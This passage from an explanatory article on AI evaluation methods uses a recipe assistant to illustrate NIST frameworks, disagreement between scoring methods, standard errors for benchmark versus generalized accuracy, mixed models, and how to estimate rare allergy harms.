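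Other recent proposals also start by defining what to test. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Kumar, 2026) uses two ontologies, or structured maps of concepts, one for the subject area and one for the evaluation process. For a recipe assistant, the first might link allergens to ingredients and ingredients to dishes. Evaluators could then see that their tests covered peanuts in satay but not almonds in marzipan, and trace each failure to a place on the map.

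NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft, is more general. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework helps organisations build their own assessments, in which "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisations want to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages as articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate.

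A supermarket with a recipe assistant might begin by asking whether customers with allergies can use it safely. Before running any tests, it would decide what to measure, such as hidden allergens and whether customers notice them. Finally, it would ask what the results leave uncertain. This order would avoid the pilot's problem of matching questions to the concept afterwards, although the supermarket could still choose poor questions.

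Marks, a risk consultant, also highlights the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being good when people make it a target. A developer could train a recipe assistant to handle the eight scripted meal-planning prompts perfectly without making it safer for anyone else.

In September 2026, NIST also published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* (Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues). It turns the pilot's approach into a guide for others, setting out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

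### Whether independent measures agree

Two ways of measuring the same thing gave widely different results for the meal planner. Annotators' labels gave the scripted tests a score of 6.30, while field testers' answers about their own conversations gave 2.03. Similar results would have been some evidence that both methods work. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations: users missed problems, the model performs poorly on single prompts, and the script is unrealistic.

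Annotators also judged the conversations from ordinary use, which helps narrow this down. On the five items common to all kinds of testing, their average score fell from 6.30 for the scripts to 2.84 for ordinary use. About four fifths of the gap therefore appears even when annotators judge both types of conversation. Users' failure to notice problems could, at best, explain most of the remaining 0.81 points, and even that comparison is rough because users answered different questions.

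The same five items averaged 3.41 under attack, just over half the scripted score, so something about the scripted tests probably raised the score.

The remaining two explanations have different implications for users. If the model handles single prompts badly, people who type one detailed request and accept the first answer could be at risk. If the script is unrealistic, the 6.30 is weak evidence about ordinary meals. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving the application the opening messages from real conversations, one at a time and without follow-ups. High scores would suggest that the model handles single prompts badly, and low scores that the script is unrealistic.

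The TV application doesn't fit the idea that users overlook problems either. Users' answers in ordinary use gave it a worse score (5.00) than annotators' labels did (3.58). But the two scores partly measure different things, since the users' score mainly reflects helpfulness and satisfaction.

### How certain the scores are

Greenberg and colleagues note that the meal planner's high scores come from small samples and feed into the top of the tree. If, for example, the 9.00 for "did not operate as claimed" came from ten labels, nine of them unfavourable, the 95% Wilson confidence interval would run from about 6.0 to 9.8.

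They are considering bootstrapping as one remedy. A computer randomly draws a new sample from the existing conversations, allowing repeats, and recalculates the whole tree. After thousands of rounds, the spread of top scores shows how much the result depends on which conversations were sampled. The kind of testing that produces the top score may change between rounds, and the method also shows how often it does.

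Resampling the same conversations can't show how an application would handle requests unlike any of them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. A single score often blurs the two, though people usually want to know generalized accuracy.

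The second is harder to estimate. In a simple case, a test has *n* requests and runs each one *K* times. Let σ²_B be the variance in the chance of success between requests, and σ²_W the average variance between runs of the same request. The standard errors are then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_W^2}{nK}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{nK}}$$

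Running each request more often shrinks the σ²_W terms but not the σ²_B term. Only more requests can reduce that one.

Two recipe assistants could each break an allergy constraint in 10% of answers on a test with 100 requests and ten runs of each. Suppose the first always fails the same ten requests, all for satay. Its benchmark standard error is zero because every run gives the same result, but its generalized standard error is 3 percentage points because another set of 100 requests might include more or fewer for satay. If the second has a 10% chance of failing each request on any run, both of its standard errors are about 0.9 percentage points.

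The difference also matters to users, because the first assistant will put peanuts in satay every time they ask, while the second will usually give a safe recipe if they ask again.

Real models show differences of this kind. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, describes two sets of reasoning questions on which models averaged roughly 83%. One set had word problems about small tables, and the other had questions about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question on the table problems than on the logic questions, but their performance varied more from one table problem to another.

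Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how capable each AI model is and how difficult each question is. In a simple version, the chance *p*ᵢⱼ that model *i* answers question *j* correctly satisfies

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i - b_j$$

where *a*ᵢ is the model's ability and *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty, which the analysis treats as a random draw from a wider population. Keller and colleagues tested the approach on 22 language models and three general benchmarks. It gave more precise estimates of generalized accuracy than simpler methods, in exchange for more assumptions. The difficulty estimates can also draw attention to faulty questions.

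GPT-5.2 produced feasible plans for 32.67% of the 150 tasks in *WorldTravel*. The 95% interval is about 25–40% if those tasks are treated as a random sample of similar trips. That interval doesn't apply to the trips people actually take, because *WorldTravel* uses five chosen cities and deliberately blocks time slots. Similarly, running NIST's barbecue prompts thousands of times would give a very precise score for those prompts but almost no evidence about how an assistant would handle a request for a vegan packed lunch.

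### Whether the scores predict harm

A risk score is most useful if applications with higher scores go on to cause more harm. The pilot can't test this because its published scores cover three applications that did different tasks, and it didn't track what happened afterwards. Field testers said how likely they were to cook a meal, but not whether they cooked it or whether it made anyone ill.

The pilot was also too small to detect rare problems. With 19 testers, there is a 14% chance that a problem affecting one user in ten would affect none of them (0.9¹⁹). If an allergic reaction followed one conversation in 10,000, researchers would need about 100,000 conversations to expect ten reactions. They also couldn't ethically let people with allergies eat unsafe food to measure the rate.

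Greenberg and colleagues cite *Reality Check*, a 2025 paper by Schwartz, Chowdhury and others, to support studying AI beyond test suites and simulated data. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, describes ways to do this, including field testing and red teaming where organisations use a system. Studies like these could measure near misses, which are much more common than injuries. For example, a user might notice that a recipe is unsafe just before cooking it.

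For severe but rare harms, researchers could estimate each step separately. They could use logs to estimate how often people mention an allergy, and tests to estimate how often the assistant then suggests the allergen. They could have people with that allergy read the recipes, without cooking them, to see how often these readers miss the allergen. They could use medical data to estimate how serious the reactions tend to be.

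Multiplying the results would give an estimate of risk, but the steps may not be independent. People with the most severe allergies may read recipes most carefully, in which case an estimate based on average users would be too high. It could be too low if the assistant makes most of its mistakes with unfamiliar ingredient names, because users are also most likely to miss those mistakes.
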